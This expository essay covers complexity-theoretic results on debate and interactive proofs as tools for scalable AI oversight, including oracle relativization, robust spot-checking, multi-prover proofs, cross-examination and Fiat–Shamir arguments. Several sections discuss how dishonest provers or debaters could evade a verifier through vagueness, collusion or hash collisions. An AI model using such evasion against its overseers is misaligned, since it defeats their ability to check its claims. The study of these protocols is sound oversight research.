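Their test question is whether O answers yes on an odd number of the n-bit strings. A program with polynomial memory can go through all the strings, storing only the current string and one bit for the parity. If n = 100 and the verifier has time for a million queries, then when it talks to the best prover, it queries at least one of the 2^100 strings, q, with probability below 10^(−24). Flipping O's answer on q also flips the right answer to the test question. But if the prover carries on as before, the conversation changes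 only if the verifier queries q, so the probability of acceptance changes by less than 10^(−24). An interactive proof needs that probability to drop from above 2/3 to below 1/3 when the right answer changes from yes to no. More computing power does not help the prover, because the verifier almost never queries the one string where the two oracles differ.

So the verifier gives a wrong answer for at least one oracle in almost every such pair. Chang and colleagues conclude that for large n, the verifier is wrong for more than a third of the ways to fill in the answers at length n, whatever O's answers are on shorter strings. The probability that it is right at all of i widely spaced lengths is then at most (2/3)^i, which goes to zero as i grows. Each verifier therefore works with probability 0. Verifiers are programs, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and with probability 1 none of them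 works.

The same method works against "for all" claims, such as "O answers no on every 100-bit string". One string is enough to refute this claim, but no short list of strings can prove it. For a random oracle the claim is almost always false, so Chang and colleagues use a version that is true about 37% of the time. It divides strings into 2^(n/2) separate blocks of n/2 strings each (2^50 blocks of 50 strings for n = 100) and claims that no block has a yes on all its strings. If the claim is false, a prover can name the bad block, and the verifier can confirm this with 50 queries. If it is true, changing the answers in a single block to yes makes it false, and a verifier making a million queries has, on average, less than a one-in-a-billion chance of querying a given block. The claim is in coNP^O, so with a random oracle a single prover can't even prove every true coNP claim.

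A single prover can still help verify a computation that uses an oracle, but each run may have only a tiny chance of catching a lie. Suppose the prover claims that a program with oracle calls accepts after 2^20 steps, about a million. The verifier can repeatedly halve the computation as in a debate, choosing each half by a coin toss instead of letting Bob choose, and check the one remaining step with at most one oracle query. An honest prover always passes, and a dishonest one fails with probability at least 1/2^20 per run. Chang and colleagues show that this protocol reaches all of PSPACE^O, for every oracle O, if a true claim only has to pass with probability above 1/2 and a false one with probability below 1/2, however small the difference. But to catch a lie with 99% probability, the verifier could need about 4.8 million runs, which is more work than running the program.

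These results say little about complexity classes without oracles. In 1981 Bennett and Gill conjectured that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one, but the theorem IP = PSPACE refutes this. Fortnow thinks nobody should have believed the conjecture, since a random oracle contains a great deal of information and an empty one contains none. His objection doesn't apply to debate papers, because they study a setting where the oracle is present. A better objection is that people, unlike random oracles, give related answers to similar questions, and a verifier might be able to exploit this.

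### Why the debate theorem survives

In a debate over a TQBF formula, the judge evaluates the formula only at 0s and 1s. If the formula contains calls to an oracle O, their inputs are ordinary bits, so the judge can make the queries. Fortnow notes that quantified formulas with oracle calls are complete for PSPACE^O, for every O. The two-line proof of the debate theorem therefore works without change.

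Debate also works on the questions where a single prover fails. If Alice claims that O answers yes to an odd number of the 100-bit strings, she and Bob can repeatedly halve the set of strings, as they did with the range of numbers in the prime example, until the judge needs only one query. If Alice claims that O answers no to every string, Bob can name a string where it answers yes. The verifier with a single prover had enough queries to expose the lie, but it didn't know which string to query.

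The theorem assumes that a program's memory limit also covers the queries it writes. Fortnow points out that otherwise a program with polynomial memory could send O exponentially long queries. No polynomial-time judge could write these, so PSPACE^O would contain problems that debate can't settle.

### The heuristic and its table

According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, claims that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The team calls this a heuristic and admits that it has not defined "non-relativizing" exactly. It would welcome a counterexample, since methods that don't relativize are often stronger. The heuristic applies only where the verifier is something like a person. If a program can check the answers, as in some work on models trained to prove their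 own correctness, other techniques are available.

The team also says that relativizing is necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that all parties can query represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machines' own intuition. The team suggests a second oracle for those.

For three complexity classes, the team lists which provers are enough with and without the requirement to relativize.

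| Class | Proof need not relativize | Proof must relativize |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing provers |
| NEXP | two provers who cannot communicate | two competing provers who can query each other as oracles |
| RE | two such provers who share entangled quantum bits | two competing provers with pointers into a memory of any size |

For NEXP with an oracle, one debater can ask the other a series of questions, and the other must answer each without seeing the earlier answers. This commits the other debater to a single solution that may be exponentially long, though the judge sees only a small part of it. Chang and colleagues confirm that the protocols in the middle column fall short of NEXP for almost all oracles, but they omit the proof. RE contains every problem whose yes answers some program can confirm in finite time, with no limit on how long it takes. The team calls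 the RE row silly because no computer has unlimited memory, and includes it to extend the pattern. The team leaves open whether cooperating provers could reach PSPACE in a way that relativizes without also reaching NEXP.

In every row of the last column, the provers have to compete. Chen and colleagues object that competition requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They ask whether a single prover can be enough.

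### How many queries a single prover can save

A verifier working alone needs 2^100 queries to answer the parity question. In practice, a verifier might be able to run the whole computation but prefer not to, for instance when it involves asking people a million questions. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, show that a prover can't always help in this case either. With a random oracle, for every time limit t, some computations of t steps have no protocol in which the verifier's number of queries grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the conversation has many rounds, the verifier has time polynomial in t for everything else, and soundness only has to hold against provers that make a limited number of queries.

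Barbara and colleagues were interested in cryptography, where the random oracle stands for a hash function. Chen and colleagues explain why the result matters for AI safety. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. For example, the parity of a million answers changes if one is false, and a verifier who checks 459 answers at random has a more than 99.9% chance of missing it.

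### Spot-checking

Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a computation makes a million oracle calls and is robust to changes in 1% of the answers. A cheating prover then has to falsify more than 10,000 answers to change the output, and 459 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing all of them. The same number of checks would be enough for a billion calls.

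The verifier also has to check that the answers lead to the claimed output, and it can't read a million answers. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works as follows.

1. The prover makes all the oracle calls and lists the queries with their answers. It then claims that the rest of the computation, given this list, outputs yes. The two parties run an interactive proof of proximity, a protocol in which the verifier reads only a few places in a long list but still rejects, with high probability, any list that differs from every acceptable one in more than a fraction ε of places.
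2. The prover sends the queries and answers at those few places. The verifier puts the same queries to the oracle and compares the answers.
3. The prover shows, with an ordinary interactive proof, that these are the queries the computation would make on this input.

Steps 1 and 3 use polynomials, but only on the oracle-free parts of the computation, before and after the oracle calls. The oracle receives only ordinary queries. Steps 2 and 3 force the prover to give the true queries and answers at the places the verifier reads. If the claim is false, robustness means the true list is far from any acceptable one, so the verifier very probably rejects.

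### Why the prover has to send a checksum

This doesn't work if questions can depend on earlier answers, as when a reviewer's opinion of clause 7 determines what the program asks about clause 12. Chen and colleagues divide the oracle calls into levels, so that each query depends only on answers from lower levels. With two levels, the verifier has to know that the second-level queries follow from the first-level answers. A proof of proximity shows only that they follow from some list close to the true first-level list. Many lists are that close, and the prover could choose one after learning which places the verifier wants to read.

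To prevent this, the prover starts by sending a checksum of each level's list. Any two different lists that are both close to the same list have different checksums, so at most one list near the true one matches the checksum.

A small example shows how a checksum can do this. Suppose the answers to seven yes-or-no questions are yes at positions 1, 3 and 4. In binary, these positions are 001, 011 and 100, and adding them without carrying gives the checksum 110. Changing the answer at position 5 adds 101, which gives 011, and changing any other single answer gives yet another result. This three-bit checksum therefore distinguishes all eight lists that differ from the original in at most one place. For a million answers, 20 bits would do the same. Chen and colleagues use a longer checksum that allows for more changes. The prover can still commit to a slightly wrong list, but only before it knows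 which places the verifier will read, and robustness covers the small errors.

### What the protocols cost

Chen and colleagues prove four main results, shown below without constant and logarithmic factors. Here n is the input length, ℓ the number of oracle calls, d the number of levels, and D the depth of the computation, meaning the length of its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Reaching a soundness error of 2^(−σ) multiplies the number of queries and the verifier's time in the first two rows by σ.

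| Assumption | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, one level | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D | statistical |
| ε-robust, d levels | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | statistical |
| ε-robust, any number of levels | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant | computational |
| low-degree oracle | 1 | n | constant | computational |

Statistical soundness holds against every prover, and computational soundness only against provers with limited computing power.

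The first two rows involve a trade-off between queries and running time. With a million calls and ε = 1%, the verifier makes on the order of 100 queries, and its running time includes a term of 10,000 times D. A computation that tolerates 1% of wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can use ε = 0.1% instead, which requires ten times as many queries but reduces that term to 1,000 times D. If people answer the queries and a machine does everything else, the larger ε is probably better.

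The last row needs no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for all the queries and F for all the answers, and the verifier checks that F(u) = O(G(u)) at one random field point u. If any answer is wrong, this check fails at almost every point. The oracle has to answer at field points, which a person can't do. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database instead, since any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But each new value may depend on every entry, as in the four-term sum for O(5, 10), so someone the verifier trusts would have to process the whole database.

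### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so an output that changes when a few of their answers change would not mean much. For tasks that aren't robust, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Checking a small random sample of answers doesn't work for the paper's own contract example, where every passage has to be correct. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one, giving 5,000 answers. If one passage is bad, a cheating prover can get the contract approved by changing three of the five answers about it. To catch at least one of the three with 99% probability, the verifier would have to check about 3,900 answers at random, while asking one person about each passage takes 1,000 answers. Asking more people per passage doesn't help, because the prover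 still needs to change only about one answer in 2,000. A question such as "are most passages good?" is robust only if the share of good passages is never close to half, since the definition of robustness has to hold for every input.

The protocols of Chen and colleagues therefore relativize only for some tasks. Debate needs one human answer for the contract because Bob can point to the bad passage, but he has to be able to find it and want to point it out.

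## Why do provers who cannot talk to each other prove more?

A debate exposes a false claim because Bob wants to beat Alice. A second prover can also help when both provers want the same verdict, if they can't talk to each other while the verifier questions them. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) compares the provers to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and are then questioned in separate rooms. The interrogator checks one story against the other, and neither suspect can predict the questions.

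Ben-Or and colleagues wanted to do cryptography without unproven assumptions. In one of their examples, a bank customer proves her identity with two cards, and the machine keeps the cards from communicating once she has inserted them. They left open whether a second prover lets a verifier check anything new. Babai, Fortnow and Lund answered this in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991), where they showed that two separated provers can prove every claim in NEXP.

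### The definition

The verifier V exchanges messages with provers P1, …, Pk. Each prover's reply may depend only on the input x and on that prover's own conversation with V. V is the verifier of a multi-prover interactive proof for L if the following holds for every x:

- If x ∈ L, some provers make V accept with probability at least 2/3.
- If x ∉ L, no provers make V accept with probability above 1/3.

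MIP is the class of languages that have such a verifier. The verifier's coins are secret. The provers may agree on any plan beforehand and share a list of random bits. Rao and Moharrami (2010), in *Lecture 10 + additional notes*, point out that the list doesn't improve their best chance of convincing the verifier, just as random bits don't help a single prover. Ben-Or and colleagues prove that two provers can prove whatever a larger number can, and that perfect completeness is always possible.

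### How one prover pins down the other

In 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Eight clauses contain x, y and z, each plain or negated, from x ∨ y ∨ z to ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z. Every choice of values makes exactly one of them false. For example, x = y = z = 0 makes x ∨ y ∨ z false. So no choice satisfies the formula that joins all eight, but suppose two provers claim that one does.

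1. The verifier picks one of the eight clauses at random and asks Prover 1 for the values of its three variables.
2. It picks one of those variables at random and asks Prover 2 for its value, without mentioning the clause.
3. It accepts if Prover 1's values make the clause true and the two provers agree on the variable.

A single prover would always pass this test, because it could invent suitable values for whichever clause came up and then repeat one of them. Prover 2 can't do this, because it hears only a question such as "what is y?". Its answers are in effect three values fixed in advance, say 0, 0 and 0. Prover 1 can give the same values for every clause except x ∨ y ∨ z, where it has to change at least one. If it changes only one, the verifier asks Prover 2 about that variable with probability 1/3, so it catches the lie with probability 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24. The provers can't do better,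 since any three fixed values make one clause false.

A soundness error of 23/24 is high, but 109 runs in a row reduce it to below 1%. Babai and colleagues note that this sequential repetition works even if the provers can talk between runs. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, two honest provers who use the same one always pass.

The same method can hold a prover to a fixed table of any size. Suppose the verifier wants to look up 100 entries in a long table that the provers claim to hold. It asks Prover 1 for all 100, then asks Prover 2 for one of them, chosen at random. Since Prover 2 gets only one question, its possible answers form a fixed table. If that table wouldn't convince the verifier, Prover 1 has to give a different answer for at least one entry, and the verifier notices with probability at least 1/100. About 460 runs bring the error close to 1%. Babai and colleagues credit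 Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser with the theorem that MIP is exactly the class of languages a verifier can check by consulting such a table. Unlike the trusted oracle of the debate papers, the table may contain lies, but the provers must choose them before the questions come.

### Why two provers can't go beyond NEXP

Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser also proved that MIP lies inside NEXP. A strategy for two provers consists of two tables, one per prover, listing that prover's reply to every conversation it might have had so far. If a conversation has at most 100 bits, each table has about 2^101 rows. Together the tables form an exponentially long proof, which NEXP allows. The checker runs the verifier against the tables with every possible coin string and counts how often the verifier accepts.

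The polynomial-memory search through the tree of conversations finds a single prover's best replies, but it doesn't work with two provers. Prover 1 has to give the same reply wherever it has seen the same messages, even if Prover 2's conversation is different, so the algorithm can't choose the reply at each point independently.

The upper bound also fails if the provers share entangled quantum particles. Entangled particles can't carry messages, but measuring them can give the provers correlated answers that no pair of tables could produce. In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that with such provers the verifier can check yes answers to every problem in RE, the class of problems whose yes answers some program can eventually confirm. The theorem is written MIP* = RE, where the star stands for entanglement. The provers may share any finite amount of entanglement but still can't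 communicate, and the verifier is still an ordinary polynomial-time program that can flip coins.

### How two provers reach NEXP

Babai and colleagues start from a version of 3-SAT in which the formula is too long to write down, so a short program prints any clause on request. If the variables have 100-bit names, there can be 2^100 of them, and a satisfying assignment is a table A with 2^100 entries. Given a table, the verifier can check any one clause with three look-ups. But there may be 2^300 or more clauses, and if only one of them is false, checking random clauses would almost never find it.

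The verifier therefore uses the sum-check protocol to check all the clauses at once. It builds an arithmetic expression that is 0 for each clause the table satisfies and positive for each clause it doesn't, so every clause is true exactly when these numbers add up to 0. The expression is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and the numbers for different clauses can't cancel. One of the squares also checks that every entry of A is 0 or 1.

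The protocol ends by evaluating the expression at a random point, which requires three values of A at points whose coordinates are large numbers instead of bits. A person couldn't supply such values, but the provers made up this table themselves, so they can extend it. Babai and colleagues use the multilinear extension, the only extension whose degree in each variable is at most 1. For example, if a table with two-bit names has A(0,0) = A(1,1) = 0 and A(0,1) = A(1,0) = 1, its multilinear extension is u + v − 2uv, which equals −85 at (5, 10).

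Dishonest provers may hold some other table, so the verifier first tests whether the entries come from a multilinear polynomial. It fixes all but one coordinate at random and checks whether a few entries along the resulting line fit a linear function of the remaining coordinate. In the example, fixing u = 5 leaves 5 − 9v, so the entries for v = 0, 1 and 2 should be 5, −4 and −13. The verifier repeats this for random lines in each coordinate direction. A multilinear table always passes. Babai and colleagues prove that the verifier very probably rejects any table that differs from every multilinear polynomial in more than a small fraction of places.

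The test can miss a few false entries, but they hardly help the provers. Suppose one entry in a thousand is wrong. The sum-check protocol needs only three entries, each at a random place, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.3%. Otherwise the provers have to defend the polynomial that their table nearly matches. Only one low-degree polynomial can match the table that closely, because two different ones disagree almost everywhere. If some clause is false under that polynomial, the sum isn't 0, and the sum-check protocol detects this with high probability.

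The theorem that MIP = NEXP implies that letting the verifier flip coins makes multi-prover proofs more powerful. Without coins, even many provers can prove only statements in NP, which is strictly smaller than NEXP. Nobody has proved that coins add power when there is a single prover.

For a problem in EXP, honest provers need only exponential time, because a deterministic computation has only one record. A problem in NEXP may have many solutions, and the two provers have to use the same one. They can agree to use the solution that comes first in alphabetical order, but the best method Babai and colleagues know for finding it takes exponential time with an oracle for NP.

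### The PCP theorem

A table fixed in advance is also a written proof that the verifier reads in only a few places, called a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. The PCP theorem says that every problem in NP has such proofs of polynomial length, in which the verifier reads a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. In the clause game, a false formula might have only one false clause, so with 400 clauses the provers could get caught only once in 1,200 runs. The PCP theorem says that a polynomial-time program can translate any formula into a set of constraints for which either some choice of values satisfies them all or every choice violates at least a fixed fraction of them. If that fraction were a tenth and each constraint were a three-variable clause, 136 runs would bring the error below 1% for a formula of any length. The theorem also implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time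 algorithm can estimate arbitrarily well how many of the constraints can be satisfied together. *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques*, by Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues, had earlier used multi-prover proofs to obtain a similar result about the largest set of mutually connected points in a graph.

### When two games are no harder than one

With one prover, the chance of passing several copies in parallel is exactly the product of the chances of passing each copy. With two provers, this rule can fail completely. In a 1991 example by Uriel Feige, a verifier sends each prover one random bit. Each prover must reply with a claim of the form "Prover 1 got 0" or "Prover 2 got 1". They win if they make the same claim and it is true.

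They can win half the time by always talking about Prover 1's bit, which Prover 1 reports correctly and Prover 2 guesses is 0. Notes from the University of Washington show that they can't do better. If each prover always talks about the other's bit, their claims never match. Otherwise one of them sometimes talks about its own bit, say Prover 1 when it gets 0. Then, whichever bit Prover 2 gets, its claim loses at least half the time. If it claims "Prover 1 got 0", they lose whenever Prover 1 got 1. If it claims anything else, they lose whenever Prover 1 got 0. The highest probability of winning, which theorists call the value of the game, is therefore 1/2.

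Now the verifier plays two copies at once and accepts only if the provers win both. The provers can do better than 1/4, which would be the value if the probabilities multiplied. They agree to answer about Prover 1's bit in game 1 and Prover 2's bit in game 2, and to assume that these two bits are equal. Each prover knows one of the bits and uses it as its guess for the other.

| Prover 1's bit in game 1 | Prover 2's bit in game 2 | Game 1 | Game 2 |
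|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | won | won |
| 0 | 1 | lost | lost |
| 1 | 0 | lost | lost |
| 1 | 1 | won | won |

The provers still win each game half the time, but they always win or lose both together, so the value is again 1/2. Rao and Moharrami explain that if they win game 1, Prover 1 knows what Prover 2 received in game 2, as if the two had communicated. The proof for a single prover doesn't carry over, because neither prover sees the whole position.

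More copies do help eventually. Seven copies would bring the error below 1% if the probabilities multiplied. By pairing up the copies, the provers can win all seven with probability at least 1/16. Ran Raz proved in 1995 that the value always falls exponentially with the number of copies if it starts below 1. If one game has value 1 − ε, where ε is at most 1/2, and its answers are s bits long, the value of n copies is at most

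(1 − ε^c)^(Ω(n/s)).

Here c is a constant that is the same for all games, and Ω(n/s) means at least some constant times n/s. The guaranteed decline is slower when answers are long or ε is small. Together with the PCP theorem, this bound gives every problem in NP a two-prover proof with one round of questions, a soundness error as small as one likes, and answers whose length doesn't grow with the input.

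Several researchers hoped to replace ε^c with ε, which would make the decline almost as fast as if the values of the copies were multiplied. *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition*, by Raz, showed that this is impossible. In his example, the provers claim that they can colour a ring of m points, where m is odd, with two colours so that neighbours always differ. No such colouring exists, but they can get all but one pair of neighbours right, and the value of the game is 1 − 1/(2m). For m = 101, multiplying the values would give less than 1/2 after 140 copies. Raz proved that the value of n copies is at least 1 − O(√n)/m, so the number of copies needed grows like m², or about 10,000 here, up to a constant factor.

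### Partners and opponents

Unlike debaters, the provers in MIP both want the verifier to accept, and they cannot hear each other. Soundness covers every pair of provers, including two liars who have agreed on the best possible strategy, so the verifier doesn't need either prover to be honest, but it does need them to stay separated. In the clause game, if Prover 2 learned which clause Prover 1 got, it could match Prover 1's answers every time, and the soundness error would rise from 23/24 to 1.

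Each debater can hear everything the other says, and the protocol still works as long as one of them does their best to defend the right answer.

### Cross-examination

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues apply the idea of separating provers to debate in *Writeup* (2020). Their team at OpenAI ran debates between people on tricky physics questions and found that dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by being vague. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong. She can choose the meaning after she sees which part her opponent attacks.

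Under cross-examination, a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what happened afterwards. The honest debater can ask it what "between 5 and 10" means and attack whichever part that answer makes false. He may ask several times, for instance ten, and show the judge one of the answers.

Vagueness also limits debate in theory. When Alice and Bob argue about a long computation, Alice has to write down the state of the memory at the midpoint. If the memory has exponentially many bits, she can only describe it, and many states may fit her description. With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate for the value of any bit at any step. The copies don't know how the argument went, so they can't tailor their answers to it. Their answers commit Alice to a full record of the computation, as Prover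 2's answers commit Prover 1 to a table.

The eight-clause formula shows how this works for NEXP. Alice claims the formula has a satisfying choice. Suppose her copies, asked separately, say that x, y and z are all 0. Bob then names the clause x ∨ y ∨ z. Alice has to give values that make it true, so at least one of them must differ from what her copies said, and Bob shows the judge the contradiction. The verifier with two cooperating provers caught this lie in one run out of 24 on average, because it had to pick the clause and the variable at random. Bob knows which ones to pick, so he catches it every time. With 2^100 variables, the judge still reads only one clause, Alice's values and one quoted answer.

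Alice's copies might answer at random, so Barnes and colleagues hold her to the answer her copies give more than half the time. If she later gives a different answer, the chance that none of ten copies contradicts her is below 1 in 1,000.

None of this needs polynomials, so, unlike the proof for two cooperating provers, it also works when the formula includes calls to an oracle.

The rules can settle at least every NEXP question. If Bob claims that a satisfying choice exists and Alice denies it, she can cross-examine him in the same way, so the rules also settle the opposite of every NEXP question. The full class is therefore probably larger than NEXP. Evan Hubinger lists debate with cross-examination under NEXP in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. In an earlier post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he explained that such rankings assume optimal play, as the original debate theorem does.

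Bob also has to know what Alice's copies will say, or he can't find the clause that their answers make false. Barnes and colleagues assume that the two debaters are copies of each other and so know the same things. This is plausible for two instances of one trained model, and an experimenter can easily restart a model from an earlier point in the transcript. People are harder to copy, so for human debaters Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two, in which the partners leave the room before the debate starts. If Alice seems to have changed her meaning, her partner reads the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. Bob's team wins if Bob's partner, shown both answers, can tell which one came from Alice's partner. They had not tested this version and expected it to have problems. They did find cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but a handful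 of debates can't show that it would work against a debater trained to evade it.

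## Does soundness hold against a prover of any computing power?

A second prover in another room holds the first one to a fixed table of answers. Cryptographers can hold a single prover to such a table if its computing power is limited. This guarantee is weaker than the soundness defined earlier, which applies to every prover.

### Proofs and arguments

The two kinds of soundness differ in which provers the words "for every" cover.

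| | Statistical soundness | Computational soundness |
|---|---|---|
| If the claim is false | for every prover P*, V accepts with probability at most s | for every polynomial-time prover P*, V accepts with probability at most s, apart from a negligible amount |
| What an unlimited cheater can do | succeed with probability at most s | perhaps succeed every time |
| Usual basis | mathematics alone | an unproven assumption that some problem is hard |
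| Cryptographers' name | proof | argument |

Thaler, whose monograph covers both kinds, explains that arguments allow "proofs" of false statements to exist as long as finding them takes enormous computing power. AI safety papers also use "argument" in its everyday sense. Chen and colleagues use both senses in one paper, which constructs "interactive arguments" and discusses the "obfuscated arguments problem", which concerns a debater's misleading reasoning.

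Polynomial time has no meaning for a single input, so computational soundness uses a security parameter λ that can grow and sets the length of keys and hashes. An amount is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below every inverse power of λ (1/λ, 1/λ², and so on). In the definition Chen and colleagues use, each cheater's chance of success has its own negligible bound, and the definition gives no single bound for all cheaters. The cheater also sees the protocol's public keys before choosing a false claim.

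### Committing to a long proof

Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol shows the benefit of requiring soundness only against provers with limited computing power. It starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, a long table that a verifier can check by reading a few places. The verifier can't let the prover keep the table and answer questions about it, because the prover could invent each answer after hearing the question. Receiving the whole table would take too long, so the prover sends a short fingerprint of it instead.

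The fingerprint comes from a hash function h, which turns any two strings into one short string. Two different inputs with the same hash are a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more inputs than hashes, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find one.

A toy version with numbers modulo 101 shows how the fingerprint works. Let the hash function be h(a, b) = 10a + 7b, and let the table be 5, 8, 2, 9. The prover hashes neighbouring entries to get h(5, 8) = 5 and h(2, 9) = 83, then hashes those two results to get h(5, 83) = 25. This structure is a hash tree, and 25 is its root. To open entry 3, the prover sends the entry (2), its neighbour (9) and the hash of the other half (5). The verifier hashes 2 and 9 to get 83, then hashes 5 and 83 and checks that the result matches the root.

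Kilian's protocol then takes four steps.

1. The verifier picks a random key, which selects one hash function from a large family, and sends it.
2. The prover writes out the long proof, hashes it into a tree, and sends the root.
3. The verifier picks the places it wants to read at random and sends the list.
4. The prover opens those places. The verifier recomputes the hashes up to the root and checks that the entries pass the test for the long proof.

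The random key matters because, for any single hash function, some short program has a collision built in, even if nobody knows that program. The verifier draws the key after the cheater's program is fixed, so a built-in collision is almost certain to be for the wrong function.

Suppose the table has 2^40 entries of one bit each, about 137 gigabytes. Each constraint involves three entries, and every table for a false claim violates at least a tenth of the constraints. Checking 44 random constraints brings the error below 1% and requires the prover to open 132 entries. Each opening contains at most 40 hashes, so with 32-byte hashes the prover sends about 169 kilobytes. The clause game with two provers needed 136 runs for the same error, because the verifier there could compare only one of the three values with the second prover's answer. The protocol is unnecessary for small problems. For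 example, a satisfying assignment for a formula with 100 variables is only 100 bits long, so the prover can send it directly.

The honest prover needs a solution to the problem and enough time to write out the table. Chen and colleagues state the general result that if collision-resistant hash functions exist, every NP problem has an argument in which the communication depends only on λ and the verifier's time grows with λ and the length of the input.

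### A cheater would have to find a collision

The toy hash is easy to break. To open entry 3 as 4 instead of 2, the prover solves 10 × 4 + 7c = 83 modulo 101, finds c = 35, and sends 4, the neighbour 35 and the hash 5. The verifier computes h(4, 35) = 83 and h(5, 83) = 25 and accepts.

Comparing the two openings of entry 3 reveals a collision, because h(2, 9) and h(4, 35) are both 83. In any hash tree, if two openings of the same place start from different entries and lead to the same root, then at some level two different pairs must have the same hash. A prover that can open one place to two different entries can therefore find collisions.

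The soundness proof turns any successful cheater into a program that finds collisions in the hash function. Suppose that no table for a false claim passes the verifier's test with probability above 1%, but that some prover, after sending its root, passes 10% of the time. Someone who has this prover's program can restart it repeatedly from just after the root, with new random places each time. The values the prover opens most often at each place form a table, which passes at most 1% of the time. So in at least 9% of the runs, the prover must open some place with a value that differs from the table. With enough restarts, the same place comes up with both values, and the two openings contain a collision. The number of restarts grows with the length of the table but stays polynomial. So if no polynomial-time program can find collisions, no polynomial-time prover can cheat this way.

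The restarts happen only in the proof. A real verifier talks to the prover once and never sees a collision.

### Why short proofs for NP need the weaker guarantee

If Kilian's protocol were statistically sound, NP problems would be far easier than researchers believe. Any statistically sound public-coin protocol whose messages total c bits has at most 2^c complete conversations, so the search used to prove that IP is contained in PSPACE finds the right answer in about 2^c steps, times a polynomial factor.

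If c grew only like the logarithm of the formula's length, SAT would be solvable in polynomial time. Even if c grew like the square root of the number of variables, a formula with 10,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps instead of the 2^10,000 needed to try every assignment. Most researchers doubt that any algorithm is that fast.

The search does not work on Kilian's protocol because it calculates the best possible prover's chance of success. With unlimited time, that prover can find hash collisions and open almost any position in its commitment to the value it needs. Its chance of success is close to 1 for both true and false claims, so the result doesn't show whether a claim is true.

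Slides for an MIT cryptography course make a similar point about ordinary deterministic programs. Suppose every computation of T steps had a certificate that nobody could forge and that took far fewer than T steps to check. A machine that can guess certificates could then guess and check one instead of running the computation. Nobody has proved this impossible, but it would be very surprising. Statistically sound interactive proofs can still be short for some computations, chiefly those with small depth, meaning they have no long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

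### Removing the conversation

The verifier in Kilian's protocol sends only random bits, so the prover can generate them itself as long as it can't control the result. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the verifier's coins with a hash of the claim and all messages so far. In Kilian's protocol, the prover hashes the claim and its root to get the list of places to open, then opens them immediately. Changing the table changes the root, which changes the list. The proof is then a single message that anyone can check, even years later. This solves the problem Babai and Moran noticed, that a third party has no reason to trust coins somebody else tossed.

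Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* applies the idea to computations in general and credits Kilian's construction as the most relevant to its own. Cryptographers now call a short one-message argument of this kind a SNARG ("succinct non-interactive argument"), and SNARGs are widely used.

The Fiat–Shamir step weakens soundness even if the hash function behaves perfectly. In a conversation, a cheating prover that gets questions it can't answer fails in front of the verifier. Without a verifier, it can change one entry, compute a new root and try again in private. If the error is 1%, it needs about 100 attempts to succeed. If the error is 2^(−40), it needs about 18 minutes at a billion attempts per second. The example above would need 658 constraints instead of 44 to bring the error for one attempt below 2^(−100), and the proof would grow to about 2.5 megabytes. A protocol with statistical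 soundness keeps only computational soundness after this step, because a prover with unlimited time can search until the hash gives it questions it can answer.

Proofs that the step is safe usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, but real hash functions are short public programs. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a blog post, warns that such ideal models sometimes make people trust schemes that are completely insecure in practice. For a long time, the only known examples were protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

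Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, broke a standard and popular argument for checking computations that people use in practice. For every choice of hash function, they can write a program and an accepted proof of a false result about its output. They can also take any program and any desired output, and write a second program that computes the same function but has an accepted proof that it gives that output. Knowing which function a program computes is therefore not enough to know that proofs about it are safe.

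In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier found the result exciting as theory but did not expect it to lead to attacks on real systems, because the programs are still highly contrived. That is reassuring when the verifier picks the program, but less so when the prover writes it, since the prover could deliberately write a contrived one. The attack doesn't affect the interactive version of the protocol, in which the verifier tosses real coins.

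### Running copies of an argument in parallel

When copies of a proof run in parallel, the combined soundness error is the product of the copies' errors. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* that repeating an argument in parallel may not reduce its error at all. Slides by Haitner (2009) illustrate their idea with safes.

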